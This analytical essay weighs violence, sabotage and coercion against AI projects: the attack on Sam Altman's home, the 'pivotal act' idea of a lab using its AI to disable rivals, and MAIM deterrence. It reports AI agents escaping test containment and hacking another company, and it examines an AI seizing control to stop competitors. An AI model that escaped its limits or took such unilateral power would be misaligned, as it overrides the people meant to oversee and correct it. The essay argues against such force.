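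The draft sets a low threshold for the size of a disaster but requires it to be "imminent". For a danger that may give no warning, the test should be stricter about size and looser about timing. A model that is almost certain to cause $1.1 billion of damage next week would meet the test, but a model with a 2% chance of killing everyone at some unknown time in the next three years might not, although 2% of eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths. A generous judge might decide that the risk is imminent as soon as the model is released, even if the harm is not. But the government would have to persuade the judge of this while a developer with better information argued the opposite.

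Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Unlike Anthropic's draft, it would set standards for evaluators and license them. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the laboratories, though they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on security and on models that escape containment. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the text did not contain everything the company wanted in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

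A compromise could require less proof for a short pause than for a longer one. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order on limited evidence without hearing from the other side, normally for no more than 14 days. A similar order could pause a model on reasonable suspicion and lapse unless the government fully proved its case. If the suspicion were wrong, the company would lose two weeks of sales. Someone who would support sabotage on uncertain evidence should find it hard to object to a two-week pause on the same evidence.

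### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 the American government appeared to ask AI companies to pause some of their research, which is much quicker than going to court. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

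The companies don't mention a pause in their own account. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They had also restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said the public faced no immediate threat.

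Persuasion and disclosure evidently achieved a lot here without anyone having to seize a computer, whatever the NSA may have requested. The government learned of a danger from the people who had found it, and eight large technology companies backed its call for faster upgrades, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending*. But the companies and the government had good reasons to cooperate, since they all depend on encryption and none of them wanted a foreign rival to break it first. A laboratory whose main product was the dangerous technology would have less reason to help.

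The companies also argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument is strong for cryptography, because someone who finds a weakness early can replace the vulnerable code before a criminal uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to safer encryption by the middle of 2027. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, because building an uncontrollable system first would not give anyone time to repair the damage. A pause in one country would still leave the others free to continue, however.

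A confidential request can keep dangerous findings from spreading, but it has few of the features that make lawful force tolerable. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Companies outside these conversations cannot learn the rules, and people cannot tell whether officials are protecting the public or favouring a competitor. Secrecy also makes it harder for other countries to join a pause. If the Chinese government wanted to match an American halt, it would first have to find out whether the American laboratories had stopped, and even a well-connected reporter in Washington could not tell.

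## Private people and AI labs as the ones using force

People who think governments are too slow or secretive to stop a dangerous project sometimes ask why anyone should wait for them. A frightened person could attack an AI company, or a lab that considers itself careful could use its own AI to disable its competitors. There is no public evidence that any lab has tried this, but private individuals have already committed violence.

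### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate and hurt nobody. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), prosecutors allege that the same man then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck its glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document in which he called for killing AI executives and investors and admitted trying to kill Altman.

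Court papers quoted in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) also describe his motive. The document discussed "our impending extinction" and said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". He faces federal charges over the firebomb, and California has charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). In July his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No court had yet ruled on the allegations.

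Moreno-Gama had spent time in online forums about the dangers of AI. One belonged to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced systems and rejects all illegal protest. The group's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (PauseAI, 2026) condemned the attack and said he had posted 34 messages in two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He also joined a forum run by Stop AI, a smaller group that practises civil disobedience. According to that group's account in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting after someone firmly told him it would.

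The head of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, also condemned the attack, calling it "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). OpenAI said that democracy had no place for violence against anyone, whatever their lab or side of the debate (KRDO). Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping to deter the next attacker. He also wrote that fear about AI was justified and asked all sides to calm their language.

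Stop AI had already dealt with a more serious case involving Sam Kirchner, one of its founders. Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders after declaring that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me", a remark that *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (RealClearMarkets, 2026) quotes from The Atlantic. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that he was threatening to murder people at the company. The AI researcher David Krueger phoned AI companies to warn their security teams. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

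### Does belief in extinction commit people to violence?

After the attack, some Silicon Valley figures accused critics of AI of inspiring political violence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026), the technology investor Garry Tan calls the attack the "predictable endpoint" of a well-funded ideology. Moreno-Gama had written that he gave little credence to intentions if the results did not match, and had described AI-caused extinction as nearly certain. Tan thinks a young man with those two beliefs was bound to see murder as self-defence on behalf of humanity.

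Some of Tan's evidence is weaker than it looks. He says that Moreno-Gama held six "community roles" in PauseAI, while the group says he had no role at all. Both statements could be accurate, because a role on Discord, the chat service that hosts the forum, can be only a label beside a member's name. Tan also includes a shooting four days earlier, in which someone fired 13 rounds into an Indianapolis councillor's front door and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The councillor had supported a data centre, but many people oppose data centres because of electricity bills or noise, so the note is poor evidence that the shooter was motivated by a belief in extinction.

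Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups, made a milder version of the charge, telling Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. This is plausible, and Moreno-Gama's writings fit it, but they also fit the possibility that a disturbed young man went looking for a cause. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy machines. He said the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. If he is right, silencing peaceful critics could make violence more likely.

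Other people make the same charge as a taunt. They say that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would be attacking data centres, so those who don't are cowards or frauds. Mowshowitz (2026) collects examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, including one critic who found it incoherent to expect AI leaders to cause extinction and yet deny that assassinating them was justified. The reasoning behind both the accusation and the taunt seems to be:

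1. Some people believe that certain AI developers are likely to cause human extinction.
2. Killing someone is permissible if it prevents human extinction.
3. Therefore, people who hold this belief should approve of killing those developers.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises do not establish that killing the developers would prevent extinction. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, makes the same point: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." The argument also leaves out whether milder measures remain and who has the right to decide.

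The danger of a belief also does not show that it is false. If a chemist discovers that a factory is poisoning a town's water, an angry resident might attack the manager. That risk would be a reason to announce the discovery carefully and protect the manager, but it would not be evidence about whether the water was safe. Yudkowsky mocks the opposite view as a theory in which the laws of physics check whether a fact could be used to argue for violence and, if so, avoid making it true.

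It is fairer to criticize how people express the belief. Mowshowitz thinks people may give a high probability of extinction, or say that building superintelligence would kill everyone, if they believe it. But he wants people to stop calling developers murderers or saying that developers brought an attack on themselves. The distinction is sensible because most people think it is permissible to use force against a murderer in the act, so the word "murderer" implies that force is permissible in a way that a forecast does not. Careful language will not prevent every attack, however. If ten million people hear a warning and one in a million reacts violently, there will be ten attacks.

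### Why attacking one company leaves the danger in place

Tan reports that when a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't attacking data centres, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone who saw a headline about such an attack would conclude that AI had been stopped. He explains why they wouldn't in the essay he wrote after the attack on Altman. If Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, decided to close it, Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders closed all its AI research, the researchers would join other companies. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy its chips.

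Yudkowsky contrasts this with campaigns in which even a small success does some good. Preventing one coal-fired power station from opening leaves the world very slightly cooler, but stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people a superintelligence would otherwise kill. Everyone would still die, just a little later. The delay would also be shorter than 5%, since researchers work in parallel and many could take over one another's tasks.

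Several readers thought he misunderstood the attackers when he compared their actions to killing puppies to cure cancer, because Altman does influence AI development. One reader suggested a closer comparison with someone who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer. Radiation can cause cancer, so the bomber is right that there is a connection, but greatly exaggerates what removing one cause would achieve.

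Another reader suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives into slowing down. This kind of deterrence would not require Altman to be irreplaceable. But executives who feared for their lives could hire guards and continue in secret. They could stop only if they trusted their competitors to stop too, and an anonymous threat gives them no way to arrange that. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that frightened leaders might even speed up, believing that having the most powerful technology would make them safer. Both this argument and the attacker's theory are guesses about psychology.

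Suppose, generously, that an attack delayed the danger by a month. In the minister's example, a year's delay lowered extinction risk by 2 percentage points, so a month's delay would lower it by about 0.17 points if the benefit were proportional. Suppose also that an international treaty would lower the risk by 20 points, and that public anger at the attack made such a treaty just 1 percentage point less likely. That would add 0.2 points to the risk. On net, the attack would add about 2.7 million expected deaths, not counting anyone it hurt or any later attack it inspired.

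These figures, like the minister's, are invented. They illustrate that even a little political damage can cancel out the benefit of a short delay if the only lasting solution is political. The actual attack apparently gained no delay. Seven months later, OpenAI had models that many of its employees thought too dangerous to release.

An individual also does badly on the test of confidence. Far more people can attack a company than can order a military strike, so the unilateralist's curse is strongest for private attacks. Government officials may object to a bad plan, but someone acting alone has nobody to notice that the plan rests on a delusion. Private attackers also fail the test of authority, because their only claim to it is their own conviction.

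### How violence could make the danger worse

Krueger expects terrorism against AI companies to backfire by helping critics discredit everyone who worries about AI and giving governments an excuse to suppress dissent. It would also lead officials to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that company employees who raised concerns could come to look like security threats, and that managers could use the danger of attacks to justify cancelling outside audits. These last effects would be especially damaging because much of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from worried employees.

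Krueger draws a comparison with environmentalism. Nearly all environmental activists are peaceful, but a small number committed arson or drove spikes into trees to stop loggers, and the word "ecoterrorist" became familiar. He also counts attacks on property as violence. Fires can kill people the attacker never meant to hurt, and an owner may defend the property with force, which is likely to injure someone.

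A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* drew the opposite lesson from the same history, saying that radical environmental groups had remained distinct from mainstream climate activism and done it little harm. Sociologists describe a "radical flank effect", in which extremists can help moderates in the same movement by making them look more reasonable, or can discredit them by association. An expert quoted by KRDO said it was not unusual for movements to produce such a flank.

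The aftermath of the Altman attack gives some support to both sides. Within days, prominent people were blaming peaceful campaigners, and one commentator wanted an end to activism by non-experts. But the attack did not stop Washington from taking up AI safety. By October, a bipartisan bill was before Congress, and Anthropic was circulating one of its own. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* had predicted that a single act would "permanently brand the entire movement". That was too strong for a failed attack that injured nobody, though a murder might have had a very different effect.

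Another commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* observed that bad arguments against terrorism can go unchallenged because people who support it are unlikely to post corrections. The writer replied that he had asked two AI systems to find mistakes, but had chosen not to make the best case for violence because somebody might quote it out of context. That choice is understandable, but it is a reason to give more weight to evidence from people who study protest in general.

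### Evidence from protest movements

The best-known evidence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 large campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think peaceful campaigns attract more people, including some from the army and police, whose refusal to obey can bring down a regime. Members of Stop AI liked to cite the book.

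Nonviolent campaigns succeeded twice as often, but that does not mean choosing nonviolence doubles a campaign's chances. Rebels may take up arms because a government is too brutal for peaceful protest to work, in which case violence would be correlated with failure without causing it. Many largely peaceful campaigns also involved some fringe violence, so the comparison depends partly on how researchers classify them.

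Krueger raises another difficulty, that a movement to stop AI wants a policy rather than a new government. If anything, he expects nonviolence to matter more for such a movement. That seems likely, since legislators can pass a law without giving up power and voters can reward them for it. But the study included only campaigns with at least a thousand participants, so it doesn't cover a lone man with a firebomb.

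Experiments measure public sympathy more directly. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined the results of experiments in which people read about violent or nonviolent protests, real or invented, and said how they felt about the protesters' cause. The effects are in standard deviations.

| What people read about | Average effect on support for the cause | How certain the effect is |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent protest | 0.25 higher | Very unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.00001) |
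| Violent protest | 0.04 lower | Could easily be chance (*p* = 0.65); 95% confidence interval from 0.19 lower to 0.12 higher |

An effect of 0.25 is small but useful. If support were spread along a bell curve, it would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval for violence includes a modest loss of support, no change and a slight gain, so the result does not show that violence puts people off. The experiments are therefore much clearer evidence that peaceful protest wins support than that violence always backfires.

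One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that such experiments miss how successful violence works. A violent organisation can frighten people into silence or lead them to blame its opponents for the disorder, but an invented news story frightens nobody. The criticism is fair, but intimidation on that scale requires an organisation that can keep up its attacks, which would attract the full attention of the police. The reader also suspected that researchers would be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works.

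Omar Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent Black protests in the 1960s moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans. But Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) found that after the Los Angeles riot of 1992, local voters became more willing to spend money on public schools. Both studies used real votes, so they avoid the artificiality of experiments. Both also concern large numbers of people with a visible grievance, and the Los Angeles result was about a local policy that officials could change quickly.

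People who defend violence usually cite successful revolutions, such as the American and the Bolshevik. A commenter on nablatheta's blog post *Terrorism is bad actually* argued that successful terrorists become known as liberators. If so, a list of terrorist movements will contain mostly failures, whatever the true success rate. But even a successful revolution only gives its leaders control of one country. Lenin could take Russia out of the First World War without France's agreement, while people who seized every AI lab in California would still have to persuade China to stop its own research.

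### If an attack would work, would it still be wrong?

Tan objects that Yudkowsky's answer about the headline is "strategic, not moral". Yudkowsky said only that violence would fail, not that it was wrong, which could suggest that he would approve of it if it worked. That suggestion misrepresents his views. In 2008, he argued that people should keep to certain rules even when breaking them seems to bring a net benefit. In his essay on the Altman attack, he says he leads with ineffectiveness because moral reasons would not convince everybody. Mowshowitz adds that people stress ineffectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that such violence is immoral.

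Still, Tan has identified a weakness in relying on effectiveness alone. If the only objection to violence is that it doesn't work, the objection fails once somebody finds an attack that does, and a desperate person may be easy to convince that they have found one. A commenter on nablatheta's post imagined someone who thought international cooperation was hopeless and the end was near. Such a person might use violence just to give their family another month or two of normal life. Losing public support would hardly worry them, because they would already have given up on politics.

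That person would still have to be right that cooperation was hopeless, which nobody can know. Even if they were right, it would be wrong to kill a stranger to gain a few weeks for one's own family, because the stranger has a family too.

Nablatheta adds an argument similar to Alexander's about the brilliant forecaster. If everyone who hoped to save the world felt free to use violence, courts and elections would stop working, and an unarmed person with a good argument could no longer defeat a powerful company. Society therefore has to punish political violence even when the cause is good.

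Supporters of AI can use the same argument to justify force against its opponents. About 60 million people die every year. Someone who thought that superintelligence would soon cure nearly every disease could claim that each month's delay causes up to 5 million deaths, and that campaigners for a pause are mass killers. Mowshowitz reports that some enthusiasts have reasoned like this and called for violence against opponents of AI, and the AI critic Gary Marcus says that an investor called for violence against him. Anyone who allows private force against developers based on a forecast must explain why their opponents may not act on a different forecast.

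The case against private violence does not require a rule that holds in every case. Mowshowitz says political violence is never acceptable, with "no exceptions", though he allows for the state's enforcement of the law. But many people admire the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. Hitler was ordering the murder of millions, and the officers had no court, free press or election through which to stop him. Critics of an American AI company have courts, a free press and elections, and the company's head has not ordered anyone killed.

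An attack on an AI company is therefore wrong regardless of its effects, and weighing those effects also counts against it. Neither argument is likely to persuade someone in the middle of a psychotic episode. The people around them may do more good, such as a moderator who refuses to discuss violence or an acquaintance who calls the company's security team. Organised protest may also help. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent campaigns give people "something other than violence to do".

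### The case for a pivotal act

A lab might have better reasons than a private attacker to think that force would work. Its employees understand the technology, and an AI far more capable than any rival's could in principle stop every project at once, possibly without injuring anyone. A successful "pivotal act" of this kind would remove the danger that remains after an attack on a single company.

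The term "pivotal act" comes from Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI, who were using it by the mid-2010s for an action whose benefits would still be large a billion years later. A pivotal act need not involve force, but people have mostly discussed ones that would stop other AI projects. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gave destroying specialised AI chips around the world as an example of the scale required, but said this was not what anyone should actually do.

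Critch, who had heard the argument from dozens of people, outlined it that year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a human can.

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
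3. Therefore, the first group should use its AGI to shut the other projects down by force.

Critch accepts the danger described in the first premise. He would mostly accept the second if "the group allows" were changed to "the world allows", since others besides the lab could also stop the other projects. At least a dozen people he met were serious about the conclusion. Others were exaggerating for effect, and he worried that outsiders who overheard them would not realise it.

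Defenders of private force can make a strong case. A lab with a safe AGI might be only months ahead of a competitor with an unsafe one, and legislation usually takes longer than that. Governments may not respond even to a clear warning. Soares argued in 2022 that COVID-19 had not led them to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although a pandemic is about as vivid a warning as anyone could expect. A lab that could have prevented extinction but did not act because it lacked permission might also share some of the blame.

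There is also a technical argument for giving the AI one limited task. A commenter on Critch's post suggested that weaker, less general AIs are easier to align and test. An AI meant only to stop other AI projects might therefore be safe sooner than one meant to run the world. Once it had stopped them, humanity could take decades to solve the harder problems.

### Critch's reply

Critch argues that this conclusion does not follow, because the pivotal act argument wrongly assumes that the technologists must do everything themselves. A lab with AGI does not have to shut the others down itself. Well before it has AGI, it will probably have developed other surprising abilities. It could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

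Critch also thinks that planning such an act does harm for years before anyone can carry it out. The lab would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as adversaries, and other organisations would be reluctant to work with them. As the lab grew, employees would know one another less well, and anyone who expressed doubts could look like a potential traitor. If the team gained a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. He was predicting how such a lab would behave, but secretive organisations often have these problems.

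Competitors would react too. Employees move between AI companies and take what they know with them, so a plan to disable every rival would probably leak. The rivals would then have a reason to race, because whoever came second might lose everything. They might also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their equipment could accidentally injure people.

The commenter who favoured weaker AIs described the choice between persuasion and force as a trade-off. A person who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political skill, and a ruler whom everyone obeyed would need no technical skill. Any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch welcomed this description, which suggests that a lab that could persuade a government to act would need a less powerful and less dangerous AI than a lab acting alone.

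Critch's reply is weakest on whether outsiders would listen. The same commenter conceded that a shock does not make politicians wiser, but thought it could change their priorities, and that people who had already prepared plans and contacts could then achieve a lot. Soares's example of COVID-19 shows that this can fail, but not that force would do better. A lab that cannot explain the danger to its own government is unlikely to be able to explain why it attacked everyone else's computers.

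Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, for example if a dangerous system escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country were building one. Tools that affect only hardware would be much better than explosives. But AI labs should not be the ones planning to build or use these tools. Similarly, a city needs a way to close a restaurant that is poisoning people, but it would be foolish to give that power to a competing restaurant.

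That comparison also explains why labs fail the test of authority. A lab that disabled its competitors would gain a monopoly on what may be the most valuable technology in history. Its directors might be acting only to prevent extinction, but neither they nor anyone else could be sure of that.

### How safe the lab's own AI would have to be

The pivotal act also depends on an estimate that is easy to overlook. Let *s* be the probability that the lab's AI does what the lab intends, and *r* the risk of extinction that remains after it has disabled the other projects. Assume, pessimistically, that an AI which went wrong during such an enormous operation would kill everyone. The risk of extinction if the lab acts is then:

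**Risk = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *r***

The table sets *r* at 2% and compares the result with two views of what would happen if the lab left the other projects alone.

| Chance that the AI does as intended (*s*) | Risk if the lab acts | If the risk of not acting is 50% | If the risk of not acting is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3% | Acting is much safer | Acting is safer |
| 90% | 12% | Acting is much safer | Acting is slightly more dangerous |
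| 50% | 51% | About equal | Acting is much more dangerous |
| 10% | 90% | Acting is much more dangerous | Acting is much more dangerous |

Someone who is very afraid of other labs can therefore favour the act even if the AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. This is the pivotal act argument at its most persuasive, but the two estimates are connected. People who put the risk from other labs at 50% or more usually do so because they think nobody knows how to control such systems. If that is their reason, it applies to their own lab too, and they should expect to be near the bottom of the table.

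A defender could be right that this lab is more careful than the others or that its AI has a narrower task, but every lab is likely to believe this about itself. The unilateralist's curse applies to a lab's estimate of how safe its AI is, as well as to its estimate of how much good the act would do.

Racing would lower *s* further. If fear of being disabled led every lab to cut its safety testing, and *s* fell from 90% to 80%, the risk from acting would rise from 12% to 22%. The plan itself would cause this increase of ten percentage points, which equals the entire risk that the more optimistic observer saw in leaving the other projects alone.

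### What the unreleased models of 2026 change

When Critch wrote, a lab with an AI that could disable its competitors was a distant prospect. It is less distant now, because Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far stronger than the ones they sell, and unreleased models have already hacked another company. There is still no public evidence that either company is planning a pivotal act, or that its models could carry one out worldwide.

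The same models make it harder to believe that a lab could direct such an operation safely. California is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that the company lost control of its AI agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings beforehand, according to *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026). These are only allegations, and we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. But a pivotal act would require the AI to work in thousands of unfamiliar places, with no chance to start again. A lab that can't reliably keep its agents inside a test has no good reason to put *s* at 99%.

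The argument also depends on one group reaching AGI first and being able to act before anyone else is ready, which has become doubtful. At least two companies hold very powerful models in secret, so neither can be sure that it is ahead, and each might fear that the other will attack first. A company could then mistake an accident for an attack. If one company's agents broke into another's computers during a test, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face, the victim would have to decide quickly whether anyone had ordered the break-in.

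On the other hand, labs now have much more to show outsiders. Critch's alternative depended on AI showing surprising abilities that would convince sceptics before AGI arrived, and a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis or finds weaknesses in internet encryption seems to qualify. When the companies told the American government about the encryption findings, officials took them seriously at once. The government already understood that danger, so officials might not respond as well to evidence about loss of control. Still, a lab director who is tempted to act alone could first try something better: let independent experts and officials test the lab's strongest internal model and examine its failures, and ask them to apply the same rules to every competitor.

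## Governments acting against rival AI projects

Officials who accepted such a warning could impose the same rules on every company in their own country, but those rules would not apply abroad. They would need a further justification to use force against a foreign project. They might say that the project threatens their own state, which has a right to protect itself, or that it breaks a ban that many states have agreed to. A state that is only protecting itself could continue its own superintelligence project after wrecking a rival's, but a state enforcing a shared ban has to obey it too.

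### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known case for self-protection is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

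Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that states would act against a rival's AI project because they stand to lose whether it succeeds or fails. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way around other countries' nuclear deterrents. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the Americans lost control of it, Russians would be in danger along with everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without people. This could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

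*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the leading AI powers' current situation, since they already have the means to sabotage one another's projects. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three writers only "expect it will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. This more cautious claim is easier to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services routinely spy on foreign AI work and prepare cyberattacks, but preparing an attack falls well short of deciding to launch one. A threat also deters only if the other side knows about it and believes it.

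The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which each side could destroy the other even after a nuclear attack, so neither dared to attack first. Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's project before it is finished, and the sabotage doesn't depend on anyone's ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to follow an escalation ladder, with mild interference as a warning and more serious sabotage if the project continues. They would attach the gravest threats to an intelligence recursion, which would give a rival a reason to choose slower and safer methods. They also want talks about which actions would cross a line, ways for each side to check what the other is doing, and restraint in fortifying AI projects.

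They prefer the threat of sabotage to a voluntary moratorium because wary states would not stop work on a promise alone. Each would want a way to detect and stop cheating, and the threat provides one until states can agree on something better.

Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that other states could consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence an act of war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". Sabotage is unilateral and coercive even when it is justified, so the disagreement is over whether it counts as defence. A government that openly sought military supremacy would give its rivals a fair complaint, but the laboratory in the minister's case wants to cure diseases, and its rivals infer the threat from what the system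 might be able to do.

The complaint is also weaker when it comes from a country with its own superintelligence project. *Superintelligence Strategy* urges the United States to stay competitive in AI as well as to deter others, so Chinese officials could make the same argument against the United States.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that MAIM would deter a determined state. The state would lose its project whether it gave it up or carried on and had it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on.

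Some simple algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that finishing first is worth *G* to a state, that an attack would cost it *L* more than stopping voluntarily, and that the attack would succeed with probability *s*. Carrying on is then worth (1 − *s*) × *G* − *s* × *L*, compared with zero for stopping. The threat deters only if:

***s* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)**

If *L* is zero, the threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage is certain to work. If *G* is 100, the sabotage must have a 91% chance of working when *L* is 10, and a 67% chance when *L* is 50. The attacker can raise *L* by threatening something worse than the loss of the project, but that makes war more likely. It is safer to make stopping more attractive. A state that stops while its rival continues will fall behind, but it gives up much less if it can see that its rival is stopping too.

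David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, also thinks that sabotage would harm a dedicated rival too little to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the rival carries on, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow the research. They add that if it refused all inspection and ignored every warning, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. The point about cost is reasonable, but the inference about intentions is not, because a state that expects sabotage has good reason to protect its laboratories whatever it plans to do with them.

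Some analysts also doubt that the sabotage would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the RAND group's view that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack, which would give the fastest racer a veto over the whole arrangement. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think a state could disrupt a leading project with far less than a full military campaign, at least today.

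*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, raises two other difficulties. The two countries are probably only months apart in AI, so it is doubtful that either could gain a decisive advantage, and it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could quickly turn a small lead into a large one, and that sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it. The second reply is only partly convincing, because although an anonymous attack can delay a project, the victim won't know how to prevent another and may blame the wrong country.

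The worst outcome would be an unplanned war. Rendall and colleagues note that after a secret cyberattack, one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had compromised its systems, so both might expect to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status China disputes, and they think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

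Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these complaints are about the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous under any policy, but a standing threat to attack at some ambiguous moment adds another danger. How much that matters depends on what else states might do. Barnett and Scher compared a world that relies on threats of sabotage with three alternatives.

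| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American race for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Little regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgement, and they favour the halt. Even so, the best case for MAIM is fairly clear from the table. It looks better than an American race for dominance on two counts and worse on none, and it requires less cooperation than a halt. Barnett and Scher warn that MAIM would be stable only while states could both see and sabotage one another's projects. Governments would have to adopt the strange aim of making security good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign intelligence services.

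### Red lines inside a closed building

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, considers how states might misread each other. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, American officials might wrongly conclude that it was pulling ahead in AI and order needless sabotage. They might also miss a new design that needed few chips, and discover it only when China had superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American equivalents.

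Counting chips and data centres is a poor way to measure a rival's progress, because better methods can matter as much. Arnold adds that research may advance in spurts and may be spread across many laboratories. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes it look further behind than it is. Even accurate spying is a problem, because a spy who can find out how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably steal its methods too.

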